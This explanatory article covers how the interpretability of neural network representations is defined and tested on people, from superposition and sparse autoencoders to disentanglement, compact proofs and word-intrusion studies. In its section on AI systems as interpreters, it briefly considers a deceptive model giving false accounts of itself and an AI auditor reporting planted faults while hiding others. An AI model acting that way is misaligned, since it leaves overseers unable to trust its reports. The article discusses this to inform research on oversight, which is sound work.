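# Whether the interpretability of neural network representations depends on human understanding, and how to evaluate it

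## What a representation is and how people are tested on it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Programmers choose a training procedure that adjusts the network until its outputs are good enough, but they do not choose the intermediate numbers that result. Interpretability research, a branch of machine learning, tries to make sense of these numbers. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...".

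Whether the last three words belong in the definition is disputed. If they do, calling a network's internals interpretable is partly a claim about people, and supporting it requires testing people or using a measure already checked against people. Otherwise, a network's internals might count as interpretable even if no person can follow them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept without reference to human understanding, as a reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts, and treats human interpretability as a property that only some concepts have.

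### Layers, units and activations

Neural networks compute in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights fixed in training, and passes on a new list. Each entry in the list is a unit, often called a neuron. A unit's value for a particular input is its activation, and the full list of activations at a layer is that layer's representation of the input.

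A very small network might take as input a picture of four pixels, in two rows of two, with each pixel valued from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its first layer has two units. Unit 1 adds up the top row and subtracts the bottom row. Unit 2 adds up the left column and subtracts the right column. A picture with a white top row and a black bottom row gives the activations 2 and 0, so the picture's representation at this layer is (2, 0).

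Real image networks have many layers, each with hundreds of units. Most of those that researchers have tested on people are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detector at every position in the picture. The values from one detector make up a channel, and *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) counts a channel, averaged over all positions, as one unit.

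A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer holds one list of activations per token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model with a layer of 512 units. If each word is one token, "The sky was blue" produces four lists of 512 activations in that layer. As Barez and colleagues describe it, an easily interpreted unit here would have a large activation wherever the token is "blue" and an activation near zero elsewhere, and a researcher who changed the activation by hand would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things.

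### Directions and bases

A direction is a weighted combination of units, treated as one quantity that may stand for something. In the four-pixel network, "unit 1 plus unit 2" is a direction. A basis is the set of directions in which one chooses to describe a representation. The units are one basis among many, as a small calculation shows. Write u₁ and u₂ for the two activations and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

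r₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2  and  r₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White top row | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| White left column | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| White top-left pixel only | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The rotation loses no information, because u₁ = (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and u₂ = (r₁ + r₂)/√2 recover the original numbers. The first two pictures are 2.83 apart in both descriptions. In general, rotations preserve all distances and angles between the representations of different inputs (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*).

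The rotation changes what each coordinate means. The first rotated axis measures the top-left pixel minus the bottom-right one, and the second measures the bottom-left minus the top-right. Someone who inspected the units would report that the layer compares rows and columns, while someone who inspected the rotated axes would report that it compares opposite corners. Both would be correctly describing the same information.

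Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether there is a reason to look at units rather than some other set of directions depends on the layer. If the next step only adds and multiplies by weights, one can rotate the representation, build the reverse rotation into the following weights, and get a model that behaves identically but has completely different axes, so the original axes have no special status. But many layers apply a further operation to each unit separately, typically replacing negative values with zero. Applied to the units of the four-pixel network, that operation leaves the white top row at (2, 0). Applied to the rotated axes, it turns (1.41, −1.41) into (1.41, 0), which describes a different picture, the one with a single white pixel. The choice of axes therefore affects the computation in these layers, and Elhage and colleagues call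 the basis "privileged". A privileged basis encourages meaningful directions to line up with units during training, but does not guarantee that they will.

Researchers who compare whole networks often want to ignore rotation, and Kornblith and colleagues argue for doing so in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Klabunde and colleagues note that ignoring rotation makes no sense when an axis already has a meaning, as in word vectors with an axis that runs from "bright" to "dark". Rotation therefore can't be ignored when the question is whether people can read the axes.

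### Units that respond to several things

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports a unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a unit in their language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such units are called polysemantic because they respond to several things that people see as unrelated. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the unit's activation affect the model's behaviour on each of these things. Even with this requirement, the definition depends on human judgement. A unit that responds to cats and cars might track a single property that nobody has thought to name, in which case people would call it polysemantic only because they had not recognised that property.

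Explanations for why polysemantic units exist are theoretical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains them in terms of bases: the architecture fixes the axes, training determines which directions matter, and those directions need not line up with the axes. The superposition hypothesis makes the stronger claim that networks store more features (roughly, properties of the input) than they have units, by giving the features overlapping directions.

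*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and two dimensions. Red, green and blue can point in directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of two units, and the reading for each colour is how far the representation extends along its direction. With red alone at strength 1, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative values to zero removes the error. With red and green both at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. With all three at strength 1, they cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme works as long as few features are present at once.

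Elhage and colleagues saw this dependence when they trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, which researchers challenged in 2026.

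A unit can be polysemantic without superposition, so a polysemantic unit is not proof of it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off unit and four contexts that never occur together, each followed by a different word. If the unit switches on for only one context, the model predicts that case perfectly and must guess among three words otherwise, for an average error (in the standard logarithmic measure) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic unit because its error is lower.

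If features do have directions of their own, one can try to find them. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each representation **x** of their language model as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a learned direction, and each f is the strength of that direction on the input at hand. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the strengths, so that only a few directions are active at a time. Each learned direction is a dictionary element. The run that they examined most closely learned 4,096 of them for 512 units. Dictionary elements need not come from an autoencoder: Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, obtained theirs by factorising a table of activations into two tables without negative entries. By either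 route, that an element stands for one thing is a hope, which somebody still has to test.

### What people look at

People can't interpret a unit or a direction from a list of activations alone, so they need other evidence, such as maximally activating examples or feature visualizations. Maximally activating examples are real inputs from a dataset on which the unit or direction takes its highest values. A feature visualization is a synthetic image that a program makes by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Without constraints, this process produces high-frequency noise, so researchers add constraints that push the result towards natural-looking images. This raises the question of how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraints.

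Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that synthetic images separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. They also show that a single image can mislead. For one InceptionV1 unit, the first synthetic image suggests that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set suggests that it responds to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly support the second reading, and include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

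Asking whether a representation is interpretable means asking what its units or directions stand for across many inputs, which differs from explaining a single decision. Attribution methods, such as saliency maps, highlight the pixels or words that most influenced one output. Even a good saliency map for one photograph of a dog doesn't show what a unit or direction stands for across many inputs. Colin and colleagues call what these methods address the "where" question and contrast it with the "what" question of which visual pattern the network relies on. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a related distinction between local interpretability, the reasons for a particular decision, and global interpretability, the patterns present in general.

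### Ways to test a person's understanding

The quickest way to find out whether people can interpret the fur unit is to show them its images and ask for a rating. But a rating records an impression, which can overstate or understate how well they understand the unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had participants move a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). The ratings varied greatly from person to person and averaged near neutral, although the same people did far better than chance when they had to use the images to make predictions.

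Participants can also name what they see ("dog fur"). This commits them to a specific answer, but someone must then decide whether the name fits. One way is to have a judge, now usually a language model, use the description to predict how strongly the unit will respond to new inputs. The accuracy of those predictions is the description's explanation score.

Other tests have a correct answer. In an odd-one-out test, participants see several items that activate the unit strongly and one that does not, and must pick the odd one. In a prediction test, they study example images and then say which new image will also activate the unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of prediction forward simulation, and they count the best-known odd-one-out test, which uses words, as an example of it.

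A more demanding test is to have people predict the effect of a change. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, counterfactual simulation, people say what would have to change in an input to get a different output. Zimmermann and colleagues used a simpler version, in which participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch hiding a different part, and picked the one they thought would still activate the unit more. Someone who believes the unit responds to dogs' eyes and someone who believes it responds to fur will sometimes answer differently, a difference that a plain prediction test on whole dogs might never reveal. Finally, researchers can have people use the representation for a task, such as finding the network's mistakes, and measure whether they do better with it than without it.

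Many of these are forced-choice tasks, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" more narrowly, for picking the better of two explanations.) The share of correct answers about a unit or direction is its interpretability score in that task, and its score may differ in another task.

### Chance, attention and comparison

Because the set of answers is fixed, the success rate from guessing is known. This rate, called the chance level, is 50% with two options and 20% with five. A person who guesses on 20 two-option questions gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high is decent evidence that the person knew something.

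People who score above chance know something, but perhaps not about the unit. In the patch experiment, where chance was 50%, participants who saw no example images still answered 60% of the questions correctly. The photographs themselves contain hints; for example, a patch over plain sky seems unlikely to matter to many units. Participants who saw feature visualizations answered 68% correctly, which is 18 percentage points above chance but only 8 above the group without images, the fairer baseline.

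Online participants may also click at random to collect their fee. Catch trials expose inattention by hiding questions with an obvious answer among the real ones. In Borowski and colleagues' version, one of the two candidate images was a copy of an example image. Colin and colleagues kept only people who passed at least four of five catch trials, but someone guessing on two-way questions would pass about 19% of the time. They also required five correct answers in nine practice trials, which about half of guessers would manage, and a plausible completion time.

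To compare two kinds of image, or two bases, an experimenter can give both to the same people or each to a different group. Borowski and colleagues compared within participants. Everyone worked through every condition, which cancels differences in individual skill and allowed small samples, 10 people in one experiment and 23 in the other. Practice or fatigue in one condition can affect results in the next, so they varied the order from person to person. In a comparison between participants, each person sees only one condition. This needs more people, and they should be assigned at random. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a study that recruited 191 participants and randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of feature visualization or to none. Zimmermann and colleagues preferred the between-participant design because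 others could add new conditions later.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three tiers by how close they come to actual use. In the first tier, application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real work with the system's help. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the experimenter measures whether they diagnose better. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the result should be compared with how much explanations written by other people would have helped. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test the system on its intended task.

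Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified version of the real task, so that lay participants can take the place of specialists. Most experiments on units and directions are of this kind, because few jobs require knowing which of two photographs activates a channel more. The results apply to real use only to the extent that the simplified task preserves what matters in the real one.

The third tier, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people and instead uses a proxy measure, a computed quantity such as the sparsity of a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the class of models, but they also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They list as an open problem which proxies are good enough for which uses.

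## The argument that interpretability is relative to human understanding

The case for keeping people in the definition of interpretability has four steps:

1. To call a representation interpretable is to say that some interpreter, given certain material, can understand it.
2. The interpreters that researchers have in mind are people.
3. What people can understand, given that material, is an empirical fact about people, which nobody can read off the network alone.
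4. So anyone who calls a representation interpretable has to test the claim on people, or use a measure that somebody has already tested on people.

The material is whatever the interpreter sees, such as maximally activating examples or a written description. Some steps are more secure than others. Step 1 is close to a point of grammar, since "interpretable", like "legible", does not specify the reader. Step 2 describes what researchers currently want, which could change. Step 3 is hard to deny, although some facts about people are so well established that they need no new experiment. Step 4 follows from the others only because it allows the second option, a measure tested earlier.

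### Three claims that are easily confused

People who call interpretability "subjective" or "about humans" may mean that it depends on an interpreter, that the relevant interpreters are people, or that each assessment needs its own study with human participants. The first claim does not imply the other two.

Interpretability can be compared to audibility, which depends on who is listening. Dogs can hear a whistle at 25,000 hertz and people can't, so audibility is relative to a listener, but not necessarily a human one. We can tell whether people can hear the whistle by measuring its frequency, without testing new listeners. This works only because earlier experiments with listeners showed that human hearing stops at about 20,000 hertz.

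Paul Humphreys defined the opposite property, opacity, relative to an agent in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know everything about the process that is relevant to knowledge of it. It is essentially opaque if an agent of that kind could never know all of this. Humphreys was writing about scientists whose simulations run through too many steps to follow, but under his definition the agent need not be human. Because the definition also refers to a time, a network can become less opaque to its developers over a year of study even though the network itself has not changed.

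Some researchers care less about the interpreter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal computations, as a kind of scientific realism that aims to find the one true algorithm behind the network's behaviour. If there is such an algorithm, it exists whether or not anyone can follow it. A realist can accept step 1 and still think it matters more whether an explanation is true. The same paper notes that many researchers doubt the project is feasible and prefer to judge explanations by how useful they are for particular goals.

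### How researchers state the argument

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, defend an especially strong version of this argument, in which interpretability is relative to a specific person. A doctor and a patient need different explanations of the same diagnosis, because the term "intraepithelial" may be essential to the doctor but gibberish to the patient. On this view, how interpretable a representation is varies from person to person, so a study of online workers might be weak evidence of whether doctors could interpret a medical network.

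Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, note that many everyday categories have no known set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Instead of a definition, they use "an empirical measure of the human interpretability judgment", and they build an automated substitute for it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, call interpretability a "human-centric model attribute" and for this reason test nine image networks with human participants. They think some later assessments could be done without participants, and they published their participants' answers so that others could develop automated measures.

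Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also cite Leavitt and Morcos's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which instead calls for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Many such experiments need no human participants. One of the paper's examples is the claim that units selective for some feature are "the foundation" of a network's function. This claim can't be refuted because it is unclear what would count against it. A computer can test a stronger hypothesis, such as that switching off the units that respond to curves will lower the network's accuracy on round objects, and will lower it more for the more selective units. Leavitt and Morcos's last recommendation, to test on people, is separate and applies to methods that are meant to inform a human.

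Research on saliency maps shows why both kinds of test are necessary. Leavitt and Morcos report that Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that has no access to the network. People find edges important, so the maps looked sensible anyway, and a panel asked to rate them might well have approved. Prediction tests were more revealing. In one study, the maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers to questions about pictures, and in another they helped only weakly. A test on people can therefore fail to test the network, especially if it only collects their impressions.

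Conversely, a unit can matter little to a network even when people can easily describe what it responds to. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks while penalising class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond much more to some categories of image than to others. The networks' performance largely did not depend on class selectivity, and some networks performed better with less of it.

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal methods, which intervene on a network's internals, come closer to the standard that Leavitt and Morcos set, but still don't meet the requirements for a falsifiable claim about a network's faults: a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure.

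### The several meanings of "interpretable"

The argument so far treats interpretability as one property. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objects that it "is not a monolithic concept" and distinguishes several notions, which involve people to different degrees.

| Notion | What it requires | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole model, from input to prediction, in reasonable time | Human memory and patience set the limit |
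| Decomposability | Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | Someone has to find the explanation intuitive |
| Algorithmic transparency | The training procedure has known properties, such as always reaching the same solution | A proof can establish this without a study |
| Post-hoc interpretability | The model comes with useful information after the fact, such as a caption or similar cases | Someone has to find the information useful |

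Claims about units and directions mostly concern decomposability. Lipton warns that an intuitive reading of a part can be fragile even in a simple model. In a linear model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who looked only at that weight could find it intuitive and still draw the wrong conclusion.

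Some judgments about simulatability need no new study. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human capacities are limited enough that people can disagree about it by only several orders of magnitude. One of the networks that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested has 89 million parameters, clearly too many for a person to work through. By the same standard, a deep decision tree or a long list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though researchers often call trees and rules inherently interpretable.

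Lipton recommends that anyone making a claim about interpretability specify a definition. Someone who claims that a model is transparent in some sense can show this directly, while someone who claims that post-hoc explanations are useful should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations meet it. This does not require testing people in every case. However, researchers often show decomposability "directly" by looking at a part of the model and finding an explanation for it, which is a human test with one participant who already knows the hypothesis and has a stake in the answer.

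*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) reads Lipton as treating interpretability as something people construct for their own purposes. This reading fits Lipton's view that people ask for interpretability because a model's formal training objective often leaves out things they care about, such as whether its decisions are fair or legal. If so, different users can reasonably want different kinds of interpretability from the same network.

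### Disentanglement

A definition of interpretability that didn't refer to people would avoid the cost of experiments and the variation between participants. The best-developed candidate is disentanglement, which compares a representation with the factors that produced the data. In dSprites, a standard set of test images, a program draws a white shape on a black background from five numbers: the shape's type, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates carries information about at most one of these factors. To test a coordinate, one holds its factor fixed, varies the others, and checks whether the coordinate changes.

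Disentanglement also gives a reason to prefer one basis to another. Rotating the axes of a disentangled representation loses no information, but it usually mixes the factors and so worsens the score.

Marconato and colleagues show that disentanglement is not enough for human understanding. In their notation, a disentangled coordinate M depends on a single factor G and some independent noise N:

M = μ(G, N)

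Nothing in this restricts the function μ, which could scramble the factor. Suppose a coordinate depends only on a shape's size, in the following way:

| Size of the shape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the coordinate | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The coordinate is perfectly disentangled, but a person who saw the shape grow would struggle to predict whether the value would rise or fall. Marconato and colleagues therefore add that, on average, μ must either only rise or only fall as the factor increases. They call a representation that meets both conditions aligned. They motivate the conditions with a game in which a person has a knob for each of their own concepts and watches the machine's representation. If turning the "size" knob moves one coordinate in a way the person can follow, the person can name that coordinate "size".

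The true factors that cause an image may also be things people can't perceive or understand. A colour-blind observer can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that helped to cause the picture. Most people notice that a ripe apple is red but know nothing about the biological processes that make it look ripe. A coordinate that isolated one of those processes would recover a true factor, but most people could not say what it represented. Marconato and colleagues therefore want a representation to align with the concepts of the person who will use it.

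Training a network on human-supplied labels doesn't guarantee this either. Marconato and colleagues describe coordinates trained to match labels for shape and size on images where every shape is in the centre. When the shapes later appear near the corners, a classifier that sees only those coordinates can sometimes guess the position better than chance. Information about position has leaked into coordinates named only for shape and size, so a person who relied on the names would be wrong about what the network passes on.

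The formal definition also relies on human judgement when several coordinates jointly encode several concepts, as when a network stores a position as an angle and a distance. The requirement that the transformation always rise or always fall makes no sense for such a group, so Marconato and colleagues instead require that a person be able to simulate the transformation. They note that this ability depends on the person's knowledge and cognitive limits, and that user studies can assess it. They also accept that perfect alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient, because people communicate well enough when their concepts differ slightly, and a tired or overloaded person can misread an explanation whose concepts are all familiar.

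### Description length and proof length

Another approach is to look for the shortest description of a network's activations. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending these activations to a receiver. The sender transmits which dictionary elements are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses this to rebuild the activations. An explanation is better if it takes fewer bits to send.

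Bricken and colleagues' dictionary has 4,096 elements for 512 units. If each activation takes 8 bits, sending the units directly requires 512 × 8 = 4,096 bits. Identifying one of the 4,096 elements takes 12 bits, so if 20 elements are active and the strength of each takes another 8 bits, the message requires 20 × (12 + 8) = 400 bits, plus the bits needed to correct the reconstruction.

Researchers often use sparsity, the number of active elements, as a stand-in for interpretability. Sparsity alone would favour an absurd dictionary with a separate element for every possible input, so that each input activates only one element. Description length penalises such a dictionary, because specifying the active element takes as many bits as specifying the input.

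A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is when opened in a text editor. *Interpretability as Compression* therefore adds a condition, independent additivity, which lets a reader interpret each element separately. It also reports that when sparsity and description length conflict, minimising description length gives "more intuitive results". That is a judgement about what people find intuitive, and it can't be derived from the number of bits.

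Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure understanding by what it allows one to prove. They studied one-layer transformers that find the largest number in a list, and tried to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some value. Running the network on every input would prove this, but lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 already require 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. Someone who knows how the network finds the largest number can write a shorter proof that covers many inputs at once. Where that person's understanding is incomplete, the proof must cover the worst case, so it guarantees a lower accuracy.

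*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form. A verifier, V(θ, E), is a program that takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a guarantee closer to the true accuracy, and a simpler one lets the program finish sooner. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence for both relationships. One obstacle was that small errors with no pattern accumulate when the proof assumes the worst case for each. Their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the network.

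In the terms of step 1, the verifier is a kind of interpreter, because an explanation lets it establish something about the network with far less computation than it would otherwise need. Compact proofs are therefore a working example of a relational test in which the interpreter is not a person. They do not test whether a person could follow the explanation.

Researchers can define interpretability as any of these quantities, but a good score then no longer implies that people will understand the representation. To draw that conclusion, they need evidence that the score correlates with human understanding.

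### A check of disentanglement on people

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) collected such evidence in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. They used generative models, which turn a short list of numbers into an image or a curve, and gave participants a slider for each number. Participants saw the model's current output next to a target and moved the sliders until the two matched by at least 90%. They could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds without success. Ross and colleagues reasoned that people who know what each slider does will match the targets faster and more often.

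The two datasets were dSprites and Sinelines. Each Sinelines curve combines a straight line with a wave, and the five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 online workers tried three models. In the first, the sliders controlled the true factors. The second was an ordinary autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild the data without a constraint that encourages it to separate the factors. The third was a variational autoencoder, whose training adds a constraint that tends to separate them somewhat.

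| Dataset | Model | Disentanglement score (0 to 1) | Targets matched | Reported difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

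On both datasets, the share of targets matched rises with the disentanglement score. The difficulty ratings follow the score less closely. The variational autoencoder has the same score, 0.40, on both datasets, but participants found it almost as hard as the ordinary autoencoder on dSprites and about as easy as the true factors on Sinelines. Interviews with a few other participants suggest why. On dSprites, two of the sliders moved the shape diagonally, which one participant found confusing, while on Sinelines one slider controlled the slope and another the height. The kind of mixing seems to matter to people as well as the amount.

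Ross and colleagues used only three models per dataset, and chose two of them because they expected a large difference. The experiment therefore shows that the score is consistent with the participants' responses when the gap between models is large, but it can't show whether a small improvement in the score would help anyone.

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task, closer to the usual tests of prediction. Participants saw one image or curve and, with the help of examples, guessed whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. This task did not clearly separate the models. In one version, on Sinelines, participants were right 81% of the time for the ordinary autoencoder and 65% for the true factors, though one would expect the true factors to be easier. Interviewed participants said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. Some true factors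 were also hard to judge from still pictures, because a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks like one that has barely rotated.

This result complicates step 4 of the argument, because the simpler task gave a misleading ranking even though it used real people and had correct answers. Many experiments on image networks also ask people to compare new images with examples, and they could have the same weakness if participants can match images without forming an idea of what the unit responds to.

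The slider task can be used without knowing the true factors, which disentanglement scores require and which are usually unknown for real data. Ross and colleagues therefore also tested models of handwritten digits, and in this test they counted a match of 75% as enough. Participants matched 73% of targets with a model that had learned from digit labels and had a separate control for the digit, compared with 38% with an ordinary autoencoder. When both models had ten coordinates, the figures were 71% and 35%. The true gap was probably larger, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched no targets, and only 42% of participants passed their checks for the ten-coordinate autoencoder, compared with 88% for the other model.

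The task requires a model that produces images or other data from its representation, so it can't be applied directly to a network that only classifies photographs. Ross and colleagues expect people to struggle with dozens or hundreds of sliders, and suspect that a representation with 100 coordinates may exceed human working memory unless only a few matter at a time. Participants can make some progress without understanding the representation, by moving one slider after another and watching the match improve. Several did this with the ordinary autoencoder, and one said it left them enough attention to hold a conversation.

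### AI systems as interpreters

Step 2 is the claim that the relevant interpreters are people. This was easy to assume when only people could interpret a network, but language models can now describe what a unit responds to and use that description to predict its activations. If an AI system can examine a representation and use what it finds to repair the network, the representation is interpretable to that system, even if no person can understand it. This fits Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process can be opaque to one agent but not to another.

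Researchers can use an AI system as a stand-in for people or as an interpreter in its own right, and the two uses require different tests. When they use a language model to estimate how well people would understand a unit, they are still making a claim about people, so they need to compare the model's answers with human ones. If the model is itself the interpreter, they need to check whether its conclusions about the network are correct, not whether they match human answers. A representation could do well on one test and badly on the other, for instance if the system recognised a pattern that has no human name.

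Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, give AI systems the different role of teacher. In agentic interpretability, as they call it, a language model explains itself over a long conversation, keeping track of what the person knows and offering help without being asked. The person, who is still the interpreter, gradually builds an accurate picture of the model. Kim and colleagues propose testing afterward how well the person can predict some property that the model computes, such as whether it would judge an answer to be good or whether a certain unit is active. Where the model's values for that property are not available, one can measure performance on a task instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

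The proposal affects step 3 because it makes what people can understand depend on how well they are taught. Kim and colleagues hope that people will learn concepts no human has yet had, possibly using newly invented words. Some units now called polysemantic might then turn out to represent one concept. A failed test shows only that these people could not understand the unit with this material and this much instruction.

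However, teaching by conversation makes testing harder. Kim and colleagues point out that the person's replies become part of the method, so no two participants receive the same material. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the interpretation then depends on the course of the conversation, which makes results hard to reproduce and causes hard to isolate. It adds that a model's fluent account of its reasons may not match the computations that produced its output. Kim and colleagues agree that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior. They suggest using language models in place of people during development, as a cheap first signal, but the eventual goal is to teach people.

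They also accept that conversation is a poor tool if the model is trying to deceive, and for high-stakes uses they recommend inspecting the network's internals. They imagine combining the two methods by having researchers change a model's internal values while questioning it, then compare its explanations with the effects they observe. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it does not control.

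Defenders of step 2 can reply that people decide whether to release a network and answer for the harm it causes, so they need an interpretation they can understand, not one that only another AI system can follow. People do need grounds for trusting the AI interpreter, but those grounds need not include understanding the representation. Patients rely on blood tests whose chemistry they cannot explain, because laboratories have checked the tests against cases where the answer was known. Researchers could similarly plant known faults in a set of networks and count how many the AI interpreter finds. A good record would justify some trust, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a deceptive system could report the planted faults and omit others.

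Kim and colleagues also value human understanding for its own sake, and worry that people will fall behind the systems they build unless people remain the interpreters. If the goal is human understanding, no AI interpreter can replace a person, however reliable it is. Step 2 therefore depends on what the interpretation is for. An engineer who only wants to remove a fault may be content with an AI system that finds it, but a doctor who hopes to learn something new about a disease from a network has to understand what the network represents.

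## Word intrusion: people judge topics and word vectors

A topic model summarises a collection of documents as a set of topics, each of which gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. It describes each document as a mixture of topics, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. The mixture is the document's representation and each topic is one of its coordinates, so asking whether people can understand a topic is much like asking whether they can understand a unit of a neural network. Researchers used to assume that people could understand topics, and printed a few sensible-looking ones as evidence. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* with a word puzzle, which other researchers later applied to neural representations.

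### A trial with six words

In word intrusion, a participant sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic, so it is unlikely to fit. It also has a high probability in another topic, so it doesn't stand out just by being rare.

One of Chang and colleagues' examples is "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". Most people pick "apple", because the other five are animals. The words in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" share no theme, so people tend to guess.

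A topic's interpretability score is the share of participants who pick the intruder. If seven of eight people pick "apple", the score is 0.875. Random guessing would give an average score of 1/6, or about 0.17. Eight people guessing at random would reach 0.5 or more about 3% of the time, so among 50 meaningless topics we would expect one or two to score that high by chance.

Scores can also fall below chance when people recognise a topic's theme but reject a word that the model placed in it. One topic from the *New York Times* had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven of the eight participants recognised the political theme and picked "taxis", so the real intruder got at most one vote and the score was at most 0.125. The score alone can't distinguish this case from a topic with no theme, but the pattern of wrong answers can.

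### Better fit, less coherent topics

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model: probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) and the correlated topic model. The models make different assumptions about how topics combine within a document. The correlated model, for example, can learn that two topics tend to appear together. Each model learned 50, 100 or 150 topics from 8,447 *New York Times* articles or 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and had no special training. Early trials required too much encyclopaedic knowledge, so Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from the texts.

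At the time, researchers usually judged topic models by statistical fit. They held back some documents (here 20%) and measured the probability the model assigned to the words in them. The correlated model generally fit best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log probability per word was −7.39, compared with −7.43 for LDA and −7.44 for pLSI. But on word intrusion, LDA did best in most cases and the correlated model did worst. Across the models, intrusion scores tended to fall as fit improved. In a second task, participants saw the start of a document and four topics, and picked the topic that did not belong to the document. The correlated model again did worse than the others.

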